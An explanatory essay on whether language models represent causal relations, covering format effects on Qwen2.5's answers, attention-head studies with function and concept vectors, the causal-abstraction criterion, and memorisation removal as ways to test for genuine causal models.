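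The most convincing evidence that a model can know a causal relation but fail to express it comes from changing the question's format. Qwen2.5 7B was right 26.3% of the time when asked whether A caused B, but 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between the arrows A → B and B → A. The correct arrow seems always to have been listed first, which may have helped. However, the model doesn't simply prefer the first option, since it was right only 37.5% of the time when the first of two options was "Yes" and "Yes" was correct. It also did much better after seeing worked examples that spelled out the reasoning, although these taught it a general rule for such questions.

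The model's internal states therefore probably did contain the right information for some of the questions it got wrong, but the gap between 97% and 50% isn't a reliable measure of how many. This mismatch may be smaller in models that reason before they answer. The "right" information also means only what the passage implied. If a passage implies that smoking doesn't cause cancer, a model that answers that it does has failed to follow the passage, even though its answer is true.

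### The same relation in another format

If a model grasps a relation, we might expect it to use the same internal parts however we ask about that relation. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this on two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models. The "causality" in the title refers to which parts of a model cause its answers. They used seven relations, including opposites, plurals and cause to effect (such as "stumble" and "fall"), and presented each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English.

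They examined *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones, and ranked them in two ways. For one ranking, they spoiled the examples in a prompt, so that "house" led to "cold" and "eagle" to "small", and asked for the opposite of "clean". They then copied in a single head's output from intact prompts and measured

P("dirty" with the copied output) − P("dirty" without it).

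A large difference means the head helps produce the answer. The other ranking measured whether a head's outputs were more alike for prompts with the same relation than for prompts with different relations, whatever the format.

The heads that most affected the answers were almost entirely different from the heads whose outputs stayed most consistent across question formats. In three of the models, the top tens of the two rankings had no heads in common, and in the fourth they shared one. The heads that most affected the answers also produced very different outputs for the same relation in open questions and in multiple choice.

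Opiełka and colleagues then added up the outputs of the top heads in each ranking and called the results *function vectors* and *concept vectors*. They gave the larger Llama model a prompt that mixed English opposites with French translations, ending in "salty". It was inclined to answer in French and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. Adding a vector for opposites changed this, but the effect depended on the vector and on the format of the examples behind it:

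| Format of the examples | Function vector | Concept vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English, open question | "sweet" rose 56 points | "sweet" rose 49 points |
| French, open question | The starts of French words for "sweet" rose 31 and 27 points | "sweet" rose 54 points |
| English, multiple choice | An opening bracket rose 53 points | "sweet" rose 35 points |

The concept vectors can therefore affect answers, and do so more consistently. But they worked mainly when the prompt already contained examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the stable heads may detect a relation while other heads apply it, or that the stable heads may be a backup that the model rarely needs. They looked for heads that represented all seven relations, so they may have missed heads that represent only cause and effect.

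This makes a correct answer weaker evidence that a model grasps a relation abstractly, even if the model has an abstract representation of it, because the answer may come from somewhere else. The representation wouldn't be a causal model either. A model could recognise that a prompt asks for effects, and supply "fall" for "stumble" because the two words often occur together.

### What would favour a causal model

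Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a precise account of what it takes for a network to carry out a given causal model. Call the network L and the causal model H. We need a translation τ from states of the network to values of the variables in H, and a rule ω that matches each change i to the network with a change to H. The network carries out the model if, for every such change,

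τ(result of L after i) = result of H after ω(i).

We get the same answer whether we change the network and then translate the result into the causal model, or translate the change first and then work out its effect in the causal model.

One example is a circuit with four switches. One part checks whether the first two switches match, another checks whether the last two match, and the output is 1 if the two checks agree. Suppose the first two match and the last two don't, so the output is 0. We then take the part of the network that does the first check and replace its state with the one from a run in which the first two switches differed. If the network works like the circuit, both checks now fail, so they agree and the output becomes 1, even though the switches haven't changed.

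The translation has to be reasonably simple. Geiger and colleagues note a long-standing worry among philosophers that almost any physical system would count as carrying out almost any computation if the translation were loose enough. Flexible probes raise the same worry on a smaller scale.

For fever, we could look for an internal state that represents the patient's body temperature and replace it with the state from a note about someone whose temperature is normal. If the model understands what body temperature affects, its predictions about the thermometer reading and how hot the patient's forehead feels should both change, while its prediction for a second thermometer on a radiator across the room should stay the same. If the model stores each association separately, we would have to change each prediction individually. If it loosely groups everything related to fever, its prediction for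 the radiator thermometer might change too.

Changing the model's internal state for temperature should sometimes change its conclusion about infection, because a normal temperature is evidence against infection. But if the note says that paracetamol has just lowered the temperature, the model should still conclude that the patient is probably infected. Stored associations between temperature and infection would tend to give the same result in both cases. The best internal evidence for a causal model would therefore be a single state for temperature whose effect on the answer about infection depends on whether someone observed the temperature or changed it. This difference should also appear in wordings that the researchers hadn't used to find the state.

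Another approach is to remove what the model has memorised. Jack Merullo and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Queloz describe, removed the parts of a model's weights that only a few inputs depend on. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage it was given. After this removal, a model might lose the fact that paracetamol lowers fevers but still reason well about invented causes. That would help separate its general ability to reason about causes from its knowledge of particular ones, but it couldn't show whether the lost knowledge had been a causal model of fever or a list of facts about it.
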